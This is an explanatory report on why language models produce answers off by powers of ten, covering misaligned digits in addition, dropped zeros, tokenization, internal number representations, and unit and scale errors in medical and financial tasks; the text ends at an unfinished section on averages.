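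A model's first wrong answer can be close to the right size even when it has the wrong number of digits. Qwen2.5-32B first failed on 34 × 29, giving 1,006 instead of 986. The answer has an extra digit but is only 2 percent too high. A horizon for order-of-magnitude errors would instead be set by the first answer that was ten times too large or too small. For GPT-5.2 with Sato's prompt, that horizon would be at least 127, unless another problem of size 127 produced a much larger error.

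### Everyday calculations

Chatbot users ask about savings or body weight more often than they ask bare multiplication questions. For *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) put 500 such everyday questions to five chatbots through their public interfaces in October 2025. Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators, supplied the correct answers. The share of questions answered correctly was 63 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62.8 percent for Grok 4, 52 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, 49.4 percent for ChatGPT-5 and 45.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

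An answer counted as right only if it matched the calculator's rounded result exactly, so the roughly half marked wrong were not necessarily far off. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7 percent of the errors, calculation mistakes for 33.4 percent, wrong formulas for 13.4 percent and wrong assumptions for 11.8 percent. No category covers answers of the wrong size. Unit errors are listed at 0.0 percent, but some may be counted as rounding errors, because the definitions put faulty conversions and rounding in one category.

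The paper's examples of wrong numerical answers show how much the sizes vary:

| Question | Correct answer | Chatbot's answer | Answer divided by correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 31.9 | 31.8 | 0.997 |
| Retirement savings | $1,009,919.76 | $1,056,211.38 | 1.05 |
| Lottery odds | 1 in 520,521 | 1 in 401,397 | 0.77 |
| Adult weight of a puppy | 57.32 lb | 26.32 lb | 0.46 |
| Area of a six-pointed star | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² | 0.17 |
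| Power lost in a resistor | 42 mW | 294 mW | 7 |

None of these six answers is off by a factor of ten, but six chosen examples cannot show how often that happened among more than 1,100 errors. ChatGPT-5 did make an order-of-magnitude error in its working on the lottery question. It gave the number of ways to draw 6 balls from 76 as 2,265,690,666, about ten times the correct value of 218,618,940. Its final odds were only 23 percent off, so a count based on final answers would miss this error.

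A second round followed in early 2026. According to The Daily Perspective's *AI Still Can't Add Up* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Register, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.8 percent, Grok 4.1 60.2, DeepSeek V3.2 55.2 and ChatGPT 5.2 54. As a share of all answers, calculation mistakes barely changed, from about 15 to 16 percent, while rounding errors fell from about 16 to 10 percent. Calculation mistakes rose to 39.8 percent of all errors largely because the chatbots made fewer errors overall. The comparison is rough because the second round did not include Claude.

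### The newest models

Leading models now multiply long numbers far more reliably than the small models above. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, has seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, each posed five times. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. In May 2025 no model had passed the hardest problem, but the grading program had rounded the correct answer, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 results on that problem is unreliable.

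Written reasoning makes answers much more accurate on longer numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3 with very little reasoning and with a lot of it, on a broad set of tasks including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting formats. With more reasoning, exact match on the longer numbers rose from 63.4 to 85 percent, using about 21 times as many tokens per question. On the shorter ones it fell from 92.5 to 86.4 percent, so extra reasoning can also introduce mistakes.

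The same study tested models on word problems from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. GPT-5.4 got 96.8 percent right, so at most 3.2 percent of its answers could have been the wrong size. The comparable figure for the small model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the original problems was 55 percent right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7 percent on the main set but 85.5 percent on a version with an added clause, which should make the problems harder. Something other than arithmetic, such as the format of the replies, may have affected its scores.

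*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) has the most informative results for models from the second half of 2026. It presents a small model that does pencil-and-paper arithmetic one column at a time, and compares it with ten other models on 220 problems. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems for each length. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three models made errors only on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers.

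Even if all of those errors were power-of-ten errors, the rates would be 1.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.9 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, on sums far longer than people normally need. The scores don't distinguish sums with a missing digit from sums with only a changed digit. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked like its correct ones.

A perfect score on 20 problems also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a model that gets one product in a hundred wrong would still get one about 82 percent of the time. Five openly available models in the comparison scored between 149 and 199, mostly because they reached their 32,768-token limit before finishing, which is a different failure from giving a number of the wrong size.

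We found no count of power-of-ten errors for any model released in the second half of 2026, with or without tools. The closest evidence on tools is the older test of long additions by Bie and colleagues, but they do not report how many of the code-running model's errors changed the answer's order of magnitude.

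## Why does a model put digits in the wrong place?

A language model has to write the first digit of a number before the later digits, whose count determines the first digit's place value. Suppose a model with one-digit tokens answers 400 × 3,000 directly, without commas. After writing 12, it has to write five zeros and then stop. If it stops one zero early, the answer is ten times too small, and the model can't go back and insert the missing zero. With commas, it has to fix the size sooner, when it places the first comma.

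### Choosing the first digit and the length

Sometimes finding an answer's first digit and length requires the full calculation. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives an extreme case. The square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with 1 and has one more digit.

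A rough estimate is usually enough to get the first digit of a product right. Gambardella and colleagues had two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B multiply numbers without written working. They ran each problem repeatedly while switching off random parts of the network, and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct digit. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. The low figure for the last digit is surprising, because finding that digit only requires multiplying two single digits. The researchers think the models round the numbers, for instance by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400. That gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064.

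The same rounding also gives the right number of digits here. It can give the wrong number when the true product is near a power of ten, but the error is small. Rounding 317 × 317 to 300 × 300 gives 90,000, which has one digit too few but is only about 10 percent too low.

Stopping at the right point may be harder. When the two Llama 2 models reached the sixth digit of 592 × 392, they most often ended the number instead, which would leave an answer about ten times too small. They produced the correct digit, 4, only about 20 percent of the time. This result comes from a single multiplication, and switching off parts of a network may itself cause such errors.

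Other evidence places most mistakes in the middle of the answer, where they barely affect the size of a long number. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models trained to multiply numbers of three to five digits got the first and last digits right more than 95 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the middle. The blog post *why cant little chatty do math* (2023) describes an early ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem with an 18-digit product. The answer had the right length and the right digits at both ends.

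### Runs of zeros as a counting problem

Writing the zeros in 1,200,000 can be seen as a counting task. After the third zero, the last few digits look the same as after the fourth, so they don't show the model how many it has written. In 1,234,567 every digit is different, so the latest one shows how far the model has got. This suggests that models lose zeros more easily than other digits, but that is an inference, because the experiments below test repeated letters and symbols, not zeros in the answer to a calculation.

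The model also has to work out how many zeros to write, and counting the zeros in the question isn't always enough. For example, 500 × 4,000 is 2,000,000, which has six zeros instead of five because 5 × 4 = 20 adds one. A model that writes a 2 followed by only the five zeros from the question gets 200,000.

In the closest test, *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but when the strings contained long runs of one letter, the copies were often too long or too short. Models often copy text by finding where the last few letters they wrote occur in the original, then writing the letter that comes next. In a long run of *b*'s, every position matches, so this method can't show where to stop.

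Repeated tokens are also hard to count because models combine information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and the average of five identical tokens is the same as the average of four. The count can still affect the average when it includes a different token. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives equal weight to a 1 and to each zero after it. The 1 makes up a fifth of the average when there are four zeros and a sixth when there are five. After 299 zeros its share is 1/300, and one more zero lowers that by only about 0.00001.

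In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a model's internal states for a run of tokens and for the same run with one more token become more alike as the run grows, until rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes them identical. They also gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the row was about 300 digits long.

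How a model records position also affects its accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained small models that explicitly record each token's distance from a marker at the start of the text. These models copied repeated letters almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,000, while larger models with standard designs failed on much shorter strings.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how far 205 models could count identical items. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Small changes in the text had large effects. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Some wrong counts were off by exactly 100, including 32 of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its limit. It made the same mistake when it answered in words, so it did not drop the hundred while writing out the digits.

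Fifty items is ten times as many as the five zeros in 1,200,000, so a general inability to count is a poor explanation for a missing zero in an everyday number, though a model may still slip occasionally. The runs of zeros are even shorter when each token holds three digits. Written with commas, 1,000,000,000 contains only three 000 tokens, but dropping one would make the number a thousand times too small.

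### Additions with one number shifted

In the most detailed study of misplaced digits so far, Bie and colleagues found errors of this kind, in steps of one digit or one token. They gave each of seven models 10,000 additions, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The two numbers in each problem had the same length and random digits. The analysis of error types covers the six models that could not run code.

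Many wrong answers were misalignment errors, in which the model appeared to shift one number by some places before adding. To detect them, the researchers compared each wrong answer with the 20 sums produced by appending one to ten zeros to either number. They counted a misalignment error if the first six digits matched any of these sums. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time. They excluded answers that repeated one of the two numbers.

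Their example is 555,555 + 123,456, which is 679,011. The last row applies the same rule to a three-place shift:

| Shift | Numbers added | Result | Result divided by true sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 | 1 |
| Second number, one place | 555,555 + 1,234,560 | 1,790,115 | 2.6 |
| First number, one place | 5,555,550 + 123,456 | 5,679,006 | 8.4 |
| First number, three places | 555,555,000 + 123,456 | 555,678,456 | 818 |

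It is easy to see how writing from left to right could produce the larger errors. A model with one-digit tokens might copy the first 5 of 555,555 and only then start to add, with 5 + 1 = 6 and 5 + 2 = 7. The result would begin 567, like 5,679,006. A model with three-digit tokens might copy 555, then add 555 and 123 to get 678, and finish with 456. This gives 555,678,456. The paper doesn't establish that models work this way, but the shifts it reports fit the idea:

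| Model | Digits per token | Most common shift | Errors explained by misalignment or a close carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 place | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 place | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 place | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 3 places | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 3 places | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | not stated | 62.9% |

The last column combines two kinds of error. Most of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignment errors, while most of those by Claude Opus 4.1 were close carries, which involve wrongly carrying or failing to carry a 1. When misaligning numbers, every model except GPT-5 almost always shifted the first one. The researchers suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first when they add numbers of different lengths.

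When a model adds two numbers of the same length but shifts one of them by one place, the error multiplies the sum by between 1.8 and 9.2, depending on their first digits. Unlike a dropped or added zero, this misalignment changes the sum by less than a factor of ten and alters most of its digits. A three-place shift multiplies the sum by between about 92 and 909.

These factors assume that the model completes the shifted addition, but the test checks only the first six digits. The researchers chose this limit because models tend to make more mistakes as they continue. In the example, an answer of 567,900 would also pass the test, although it has the right length and is only 16 percent too low. The study therefore measures how often models begin a shifted addition, not how often their final answers are ten or a thousand times too large.

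### Carries and runaway answers

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to predict each carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Bie and colleagues found that mistakes cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where the carry is hardest to predict. In 11 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2 instead of 3. In 10 + 19, that column adds up to 9, and a model that carries by mistake begins with 3 instead of 2. They call these mistakes close carry errors.

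Wen and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *Close enough?*, attribute similar errors to noise. They propose that a model holds an approximate value for what the columns to the right will contribute, then rounds it down to a whole carry. Sums of 9 and 10 are on opposite sides of the boundary for carrying, so a little noise can change the carry. This explanation worked for ten-digit additions, but *Close enough?* found that it did not fit two-digit multiplications.

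Close carry errors also seem to occur independently. Bie and colleagues assume that a model has the same probability *p* of failing at each close carry, so it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About one column in five has a close carry. If *p* were 1 percent, a 20-digit addition with four close carries would succeed about 96 percent of the time, and a 75-digit addition with 15 would succeed about 86 percent.

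They checked this idea on problems with exactly 15 close carries, by counting how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The results often matched the prediction, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

A wrong carry changes one digit by one, so it rarely has much effect on the size of a long sum. The effect is large when the model misses a carry that should create a new first digit. For 6,100 + 4,200 = 10,300, an answer of 300 counts as a close carry error because only the leading 1 is missing, yet it is 34 times too small. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

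Some models also gave what the researchers call runaway answers, which are at least 50 percent longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. If the correct sum has 20 digits, a runaway answer has at least 30 and is more than a billion times too large. For any sum of three digits or more, a runaway answer is an order-of-magnitude error. Like the overlong copies of repeated letters, these answers happen because the model fails to stop. But the additions used random digits, so long runs of one digit can't be the usual cause.

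### Do longer tokens cause misplaced digits?

The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects how often it misaligns digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. The rate of misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with number length in a three-digit cycle, but the models with one-digit tokens did not show this pattern.

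The models that use one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so this doesn't mean that such tokens are safer. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help if they are all the same length. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokenization.

Singh and Strouse added separators to numbers to change how a single model, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, splits them into tokens. Without commas, it splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, has one more digit and becomes 118, 315 and 36, so its tokens don't line up with those of the numbers being added. Commas group the digits from the right, which aligns the tokens. Adding commas raised accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6 to 97.8 percent. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well,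 which suggests that the grouping matters more than the familiar look of commas.

In a larger test without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of sums right when the result was longer than both numbers. In nearly all the wrong answers, it wrote the first three digits correctly and got the fourth wrong. A sum that gains a digit always begins with 1, so an error that starts at the fourth digit changes its value by less than 1 percent. Only 0.5 percent of the answers had the wrong length or were invalid. Badly aligned tokens can therefore greatly reduce exact-match accuracy while barely changing the size of the answer.

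The same study also contains a rare example of a model adding zeros. Singh and Strouse put separators in unusual places, writing 8302080 as 830,208,0, for example. In a few of the replies they read, GPT-3.5 seemed to "correct" such numbers by adding zeros at the end. Reading 830,208,0 as 830,208,000 would make the number 100 times too large. They did not count how often this happened.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

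Errors in short sums suggest that models represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Its typical errors, such as 633 for 833, are close to the correct answer in their digits but far from it in value. If the model stored each total as one approximate quantity, small errors should be the most common. Levy and Geva saw a similar pattern when GPT-4o added 15 numbers.

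They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. The model was right 94 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the size of the difference, although an approximate sense of size should make 121 and 171 easier to compare than 121 and 127.

To look for stored digits directly, Levy and Geva used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity to read out a piece of information. Their probes place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with ten positions. A digit *t* corresponds to the point

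(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)),

so 9 lies next to both 8 and 0. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over the model's layers from the third onward, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A probe that treated each whole number as one of 2,000 positions on a circle succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Probes for number systems other than base 10 did much worse as well, although base 5 reached 67 and 72 percent.

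A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the stored digits. They gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A number chosen at random would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The stored digits therefore affect the answer, but the researchers acknowledge that, given the many failures, the model may also use other representations.

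Researchers have suggested that storing digits separately protects against noise. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity, a 1 percent error could turn it into 121. If the model instead stored each digit as a position on a circle, the same small disturbance would not be enough to move a digit to the next position.

### A separate sense of size

Other studies have found that models also represent roughly how large a number is. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes numbers arranged along a compressed line inside the model, somewhat like a logarithmic scale.

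In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate this sense of size from the effect of the digits. Cacioli measured the distances between the internal states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The numbers' logarithms accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in those distances, and the number of digits accounted for 8 to 15 percent. Levy and Geva's results are compatible with this, because a model can store both exact digits and an approximate size. But Cacioli compared size with how many digits a number has, not with which digits they are, so the percentages don't show whether size or exact digits matter more in arithmetic.

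The size information can be fairly precise. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that probes recovered numbers from Mistral-7B with a median relative error of 2.3 percent in simple test sentences and 19 percent in scientific papers. Both errors are far smaller than a factor of ten. But a median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and in the scientific papers the probe explained only about half of the variation in the numbers' logarithms.

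Models don't always use the information a probe can find. The same paper asked seven small models to compare numbers in different formats, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes identified the larger number more than 93 percent of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Cacioli directly changed the size information in Llama 3 8B. At an early layer, this shifted the probability of the model's answers to comparison questions by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for changes in random directions. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, changing the size information had almost no effect.

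Two studies that *Close enough?* summarizes suggest how a model could represent both a number's digits and its size. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that one set of components in a model approximates the size of an answer while another works out exact features, such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers arranged on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Distance along the coil can represent size, and position around it can represent a digit.

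### What could cause a dropped zero?

Storing digits separately explains why a model might write 633 instead of 833, but not why it would drop a zero. When 1,200 becomes 120, the thousands digit changes from 1 to 0, the hundreds digit from 2 to 1 and the tens digit from 0 to 2. A fault in one stored digit would more likely produce something like 1,700 or 200. This suggests that the model drops the zero when it turns its result into text, though no experiment described here tests that directly.

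An estimate of the answer's size should help prevent such mistakes, since 120,000 and 1,200,000 are far apart even on a logarithmic scale. This may explain why small models usually get the length of a product right and why their average error in short multiplications can be so small. If a model still drops a zero, either its estimate was wrong or the estimate did not affect when the model stopped writing digits. Dai and Fan found something similar in their counting task, where they could read the count from the internal states of six models, but changing that reading just before the answer almost never changed what the models wrote.

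Misalignment can make an answer much too large or too small, but it usually changes the digits as well. It could also occur within a longer multiplication, where each row has to start one place further left than the row above. For 23 × 45, the correct rows are 115 and 920, which add to 1,035. If the model doesn't shift the second row, it adds 115 and 92 and gets 207, which is a fifth of the correct answer but doesn't look like 1,035 with a missing digit.

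A dropped zero looks most like a counting error, but the evidence that models make counting errors comes from much longer repeated sequences. A direct test would ask a model to write 1.2 million and 1.234567 million in digits, along with many similar pairs. Neither number requires a calculation, and both have seven digits. If models lost digits more often from the round numbers, the repeated zeros would be the likely cause.

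## How do units and words like "thousands" produce wrong factors?

A unit such as "mg" or a word such as "thousands" is a factor. A model that ignores it, misreads it or applies it twice can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or 1,000,000 even when its arithmetic is correct.

### Prefixes, squares and cubes

A metric prefix multiplies a unit by a power of ten. A milligram (mg) is a thousandth of a gram and a microgram (µg) is a millionth, so 1 mg is 1,000 µg. If a patient takes 50 µg of a drug twice a day for 30 days, the total is 50 × 2 × 30 = 3,000 µg, or 3 mg. A model that answers 3,000 mg has multiplied correctly but given the wrong unit, so its answer is 1,000 times too large.

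Other conversions involve factors that are not powers of ten. Laboratories report creatinine, a waste product in the blood that shows how well the kidneys work, in either µmol/L or mg/dL. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that enters 134 µmol/L into the MDRD formula as 134 mg/dL. The correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the input is about 88 times too large. The formula raises creatinine to the power −1.154, so the estimate of kidney function is about 176 times too small, and its digits would not suggest a unit error.

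Converting areas and volumes takes larger factors than converting lengths. One kilometer is 1,000 meters, but 1 km² is 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 m², and 1 km³ is 1,000,000,000 m³. A field of 5 km² covers 5,000,000 m². Using the factor for lengths gives 5,000 m², which is 1,000 times too small. Dividing by a million instead of multiplying gives 0.000005 m², which is a trillion times too small.

### An area multiplied by a million

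*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) provides a well-documented case. Between June and August 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and math problems, once with access to Wolfram Alpha, an online calculation service, and once with Code Interpreter, which let it write and run Python code. They published many of the outputs in *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems* (2024).

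One problem asks for the area, in square kilometers, of the flat triangle through the Earth with corners at Buenos Aires, Cincinnati and Delhi. The correct answer is 41,111,600 km², but GPT-4 with Code Interpreter answered about 1.16 × 10¹⁴ km².

GPT-4 made two mistakes. It calculated the area of the curved triangle on the Earth's surface, about 116 million km², which is 2.8 times the area of the flat one. This figure was already in square kilometers, but the code then multiplied it by a million:

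`area_sq_km = area * 10**6`

The two mistakes together made the answer 2.8 million times too large. Without the extra conversion, it would have been wrong by less than a factor of three.

Multiplying square kilometers by a million gives square meters, so the code correctly found the area of the curved triangle in square meters but stored it under a name that means "square kilometers". The line would have been wrong even if the area had started out in square meters, because the code should have divided by a million. The final answer is more than 200,000 times the surface area of the Earth.

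With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 avoided this mistake but still got the problem wrong, with an answer about half the correct value. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the right answer in meters, but GPT-4 failed to convert it to astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun) despite calling the service eight times.

Davis (2024) repeated the test in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, and the later model o1-preview solved the area problem. The answers had been online for a year by then, but Davis doubts that this made much difference.

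### Table headings, millions and billions

Financial tables often give the scale only once, in a heading such as "in thousands". Under that heading, 412,500 means $412.5 million, and a model that reports $412,500 is off by a factor of 1,000. If the heading is "in millions", the same mistake puts the answer off by a factor of a million. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "$150" instead of "$150 million".

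Writing the number out in full can cause the opposite problem. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of how well software converts documents into text, includes an error type called "scale lost", in which 412.5 million becomes 412500000 with no indication of the scale. A reader who assumes that the figures are still in millions would read this as 412.5 trillion.

Confusing a million with a billion produces an error of a factor of 1,000. Suppose a company's revenue rises from 950 million to 1.2 billion dollars, an increase of 26 percent. A model that compares 950 with 1.2 will report a fall of 99.9 percent. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test on company filings, includes questions that compare one company's reports over several years, and notes that the units can vary between reports. Translation is another risk, because the German word "Billion" means "trillion" in English.

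A conversion can also happen twice, or not at all, when a model shares the work with a program. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values from physics graphs. One graph showed the square of the quantity the system needed, so the system had to take a square root. Sometimes both the model and the program took it, and sometimes neither did. As a result, correct readings of the graph produced final values that were wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. When only the program did the conversion, the error fell to about 10 percent.

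### Commas and decimal points

In English, 1,200 means twelve hundred and 3.5 means three and a half. German and Greek swap the comma and the point and write 1.200 and 3,5. A model that reads the German 1.200 as an English number gets 1.2, which is 1,000 times too small.

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, list six ways of writing the same number, including 922,436.38 in the United States, 922.436,38 in much of Europe and 9,22,436.38 in India. They estimate that the American and British format accounts for about 63 percent of formatted numbers in training text, and the European one for about 7 percent. When they tested models on 336 calculations in each format, accuracy was substantially lower in underrepresented formats and scripts. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers were off by a power of ten.

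A number like 922.436,38 has only one sensible reading, because it contains both a period and a comma, and the decimal mark must come last. But 1.200 can mean 1,200 or 1.2, depending on the language or context. According to *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021), translation systems of the time often left these marks unchanged. If the English 1,200 is copied into a German text, it means 1.2.

The grading program can make the same mistake. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a model trained to reason in Greek, the program removed commas and treated every point as a decimal point, so it read 114.200 as 114.2 and marked five correct answers wrong. It would also have read 3,5 as 35, which could make a wrong answer count as right. The five answers were less than half a percent of the 1,100 graded, so they barely affected the score.

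Errors can also enter before the number reaches the model. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a financial document in which the conversion from PDF to text moved some decimal points into the table cell below. Interest rates of 11.00 percent became 1100, so a model that copies the figure correctly still gives a rate 100 times too high. Only 0.09 percent of the rows with numbers had such an error, but the affected rows were clustered, so some questions were much more likely to be affected.

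### How common are unit and scale errors?

These errors are most common when the scale is separate from the number. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small, openly available models 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large American companies. Each question came with three pages, which contained an answer for 875 of the questions. The models had to give a value, its scale and an exact quotation containing the number. A program checked whether the quotation was genuine and contained the value.

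Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to the answerable questions passed every check. About 540 of these (57 percent) had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, which is about 6 percent of all answers to those questions. The true rate may be higher, because Nandula did not classify wrong answers that failed a check. Pages that omit the scale explain few of these scale and unit errors, since leaving out 30 questions with such pages lowers the share only from 57 to 54 percent.

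Zhang and colleagues removed 2,406 numbers from the annual reports of 453 companies and asked 16 models to restore them from the surrounding text and tables. Llama-3.3-70B got 37.0 percent right. Correcting only its scale errors would have raised its score to 57.7 percent, so they account for about a third of its wrong answers. The paper doesn't report this figure for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, but it got 95.6 percent right, so at most 4.4 percent of its answers were scale errors.

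The rate was lower in *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial calculations. Six models answered the same 200 questions, and between 1.5 and 6.0 percent of each model's answers had a unit or precision error. This category includes rounding mistakes, so the share of unit errors alone may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 940 cases that required a calculation from a patient's notes. Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning in writing without tools, made 204 unit-conversion errors, about one for every five cases. Not all of them were order-of-magnitude errors, since treating pounds as kilograms changes a weight by only a factor of 2.2. For one heart measurement, the questions asked for seconds but the original answer key gave milliseconds, so the researchers removed those cases.

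Recent leading models do much better on a related task. On *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, four of twelve models got at least 99.3 percent of their answers within the allowed tolerance, so large unit errors affected at most 0.7 percent of them.

In other sciences, the frequency of unit errors varies by subject. Confused units and magnitudes were common in the wireless test by Tong and colleagues, but *CMPhysBench* (2025), on the physics of solids and liquids, found no more than six unit errors for any of 17 models. Unit errors made up less than 2 percent of each model's errors, most of which came from misused concepts. Many problems in this field require a formula rather than a number, so models have fewer opportunities to get a unit wrong.

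### How do these errors differ from dropped zeros?

As the problem of the carpenter's boards showed, a calculator that would prevent a dropped zero can leave a unit error in place. Wang and colleagues measured this difference with Llama 3.1 8B by letting it run code, supplying it with the correct medical formula, or doing both:

| Help given to the model | Arithmetic errors | Unit-conversion errors |
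|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 204 |
| Code | 91 | 181 |
| Formula | 318 | 107 |
| Code and formula | 74 | 83 |

Code alone reduced arithmetic errors by 79 percent but unit-conversion errors by only 11 percent. Supplying the formula reduced unit errors more, perhaps because the formula shows which units to use.

This is good evidence that a calculator leaves most unit errors in place, but it comes from one small model. Another language model classified the errors, and the researchers report how well it agreed with medical experts on six types of error, but not on unit conversion. They also didn't count dropped zeros separately from other arithmetic mistakes.

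A unit error should also be more likely than a dropped zero to recur when someone asks the same question again. If a table gives its scale only in a distant heading, the heading will be just as easy to miss the second time. A dropped zero may occur when the model is almost equally likely to write another zero or stop, so a second attempt can give a different result.

This second difference is inferred, not measured. Many tests ask each question once and have the model always choose the most likely token. Under that setting, even a dropped zero will usually recur, so repeating the question would not separate the two kinds of error. Atta-Duncan repeated only ten prompts per model, and Mistral Small 4's answers to nine of them stayed the same. Nandula repeated questions only when the first answer had failed a check, so the scale errors that passed were never retried.

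The closest evidence comes from similar questions, not from the same question asked repeatedly. Mistral Small 4 made 265 power-of-ten errors on converted units. Of these, 158 came from 300 questions about repeated lengths, like the carpenter's boards question, and 95 came from 300 questions about a fraction of a container's capacity. It made only 12 on 200 questions about differences in distance, and none on 200 about combined volumes. A type of question that causes one unit error is therefore likely to cause more.

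Unit errors don't always recur, however. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that overlooked "in millions" when asked for a company's revenue. After a second model judged the answer poor, the first tried again and read the scale correctly. This was a single example, and the second attempt followed a warning that something was wrong. A proper test would be to ask questions that had produced each kind of error many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compare how often the same wrong factor came back.

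## What do averages and trimmed means hide?

Most tests condense a model's errors into one average. When a few answers are ten times too large, that average may become enormous or may not move at all, depending on which kind the tester chose. Four kinds are common:

- The mean is the sum of all the errors divided by the number of answers.
- The median is the middle error when they stand in order of size. With an even number of answers, it lies halfway between the middle two.
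- A capped mean replaces every error above a chosen limit with the limit itself, then takes the mean.
- A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the smallest and largest errors and takes the mean of the rest. Trimming 100 answers by 5 percent at each end leaves 90.

These measures differ in how many bad values it takes to distort them. One is enough to distort the mean. One can also distort a capped mean, but one answer in 100 can raise it by no more than a hundredth of the cap. A mean trimmed by 5 percent at each end can tolerate 5 percent bad values, and the median can tolerate just under half.

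Relative error is never negative, so answers that are ten times too large or too small are always among the largest errors. Trimming the smallest errors removes only good answers. A trimmed mean that discards 10 percent of answers, half from each end, can therefore remove bad answers equal to at most 5 percent of the total.

### One hundred answers

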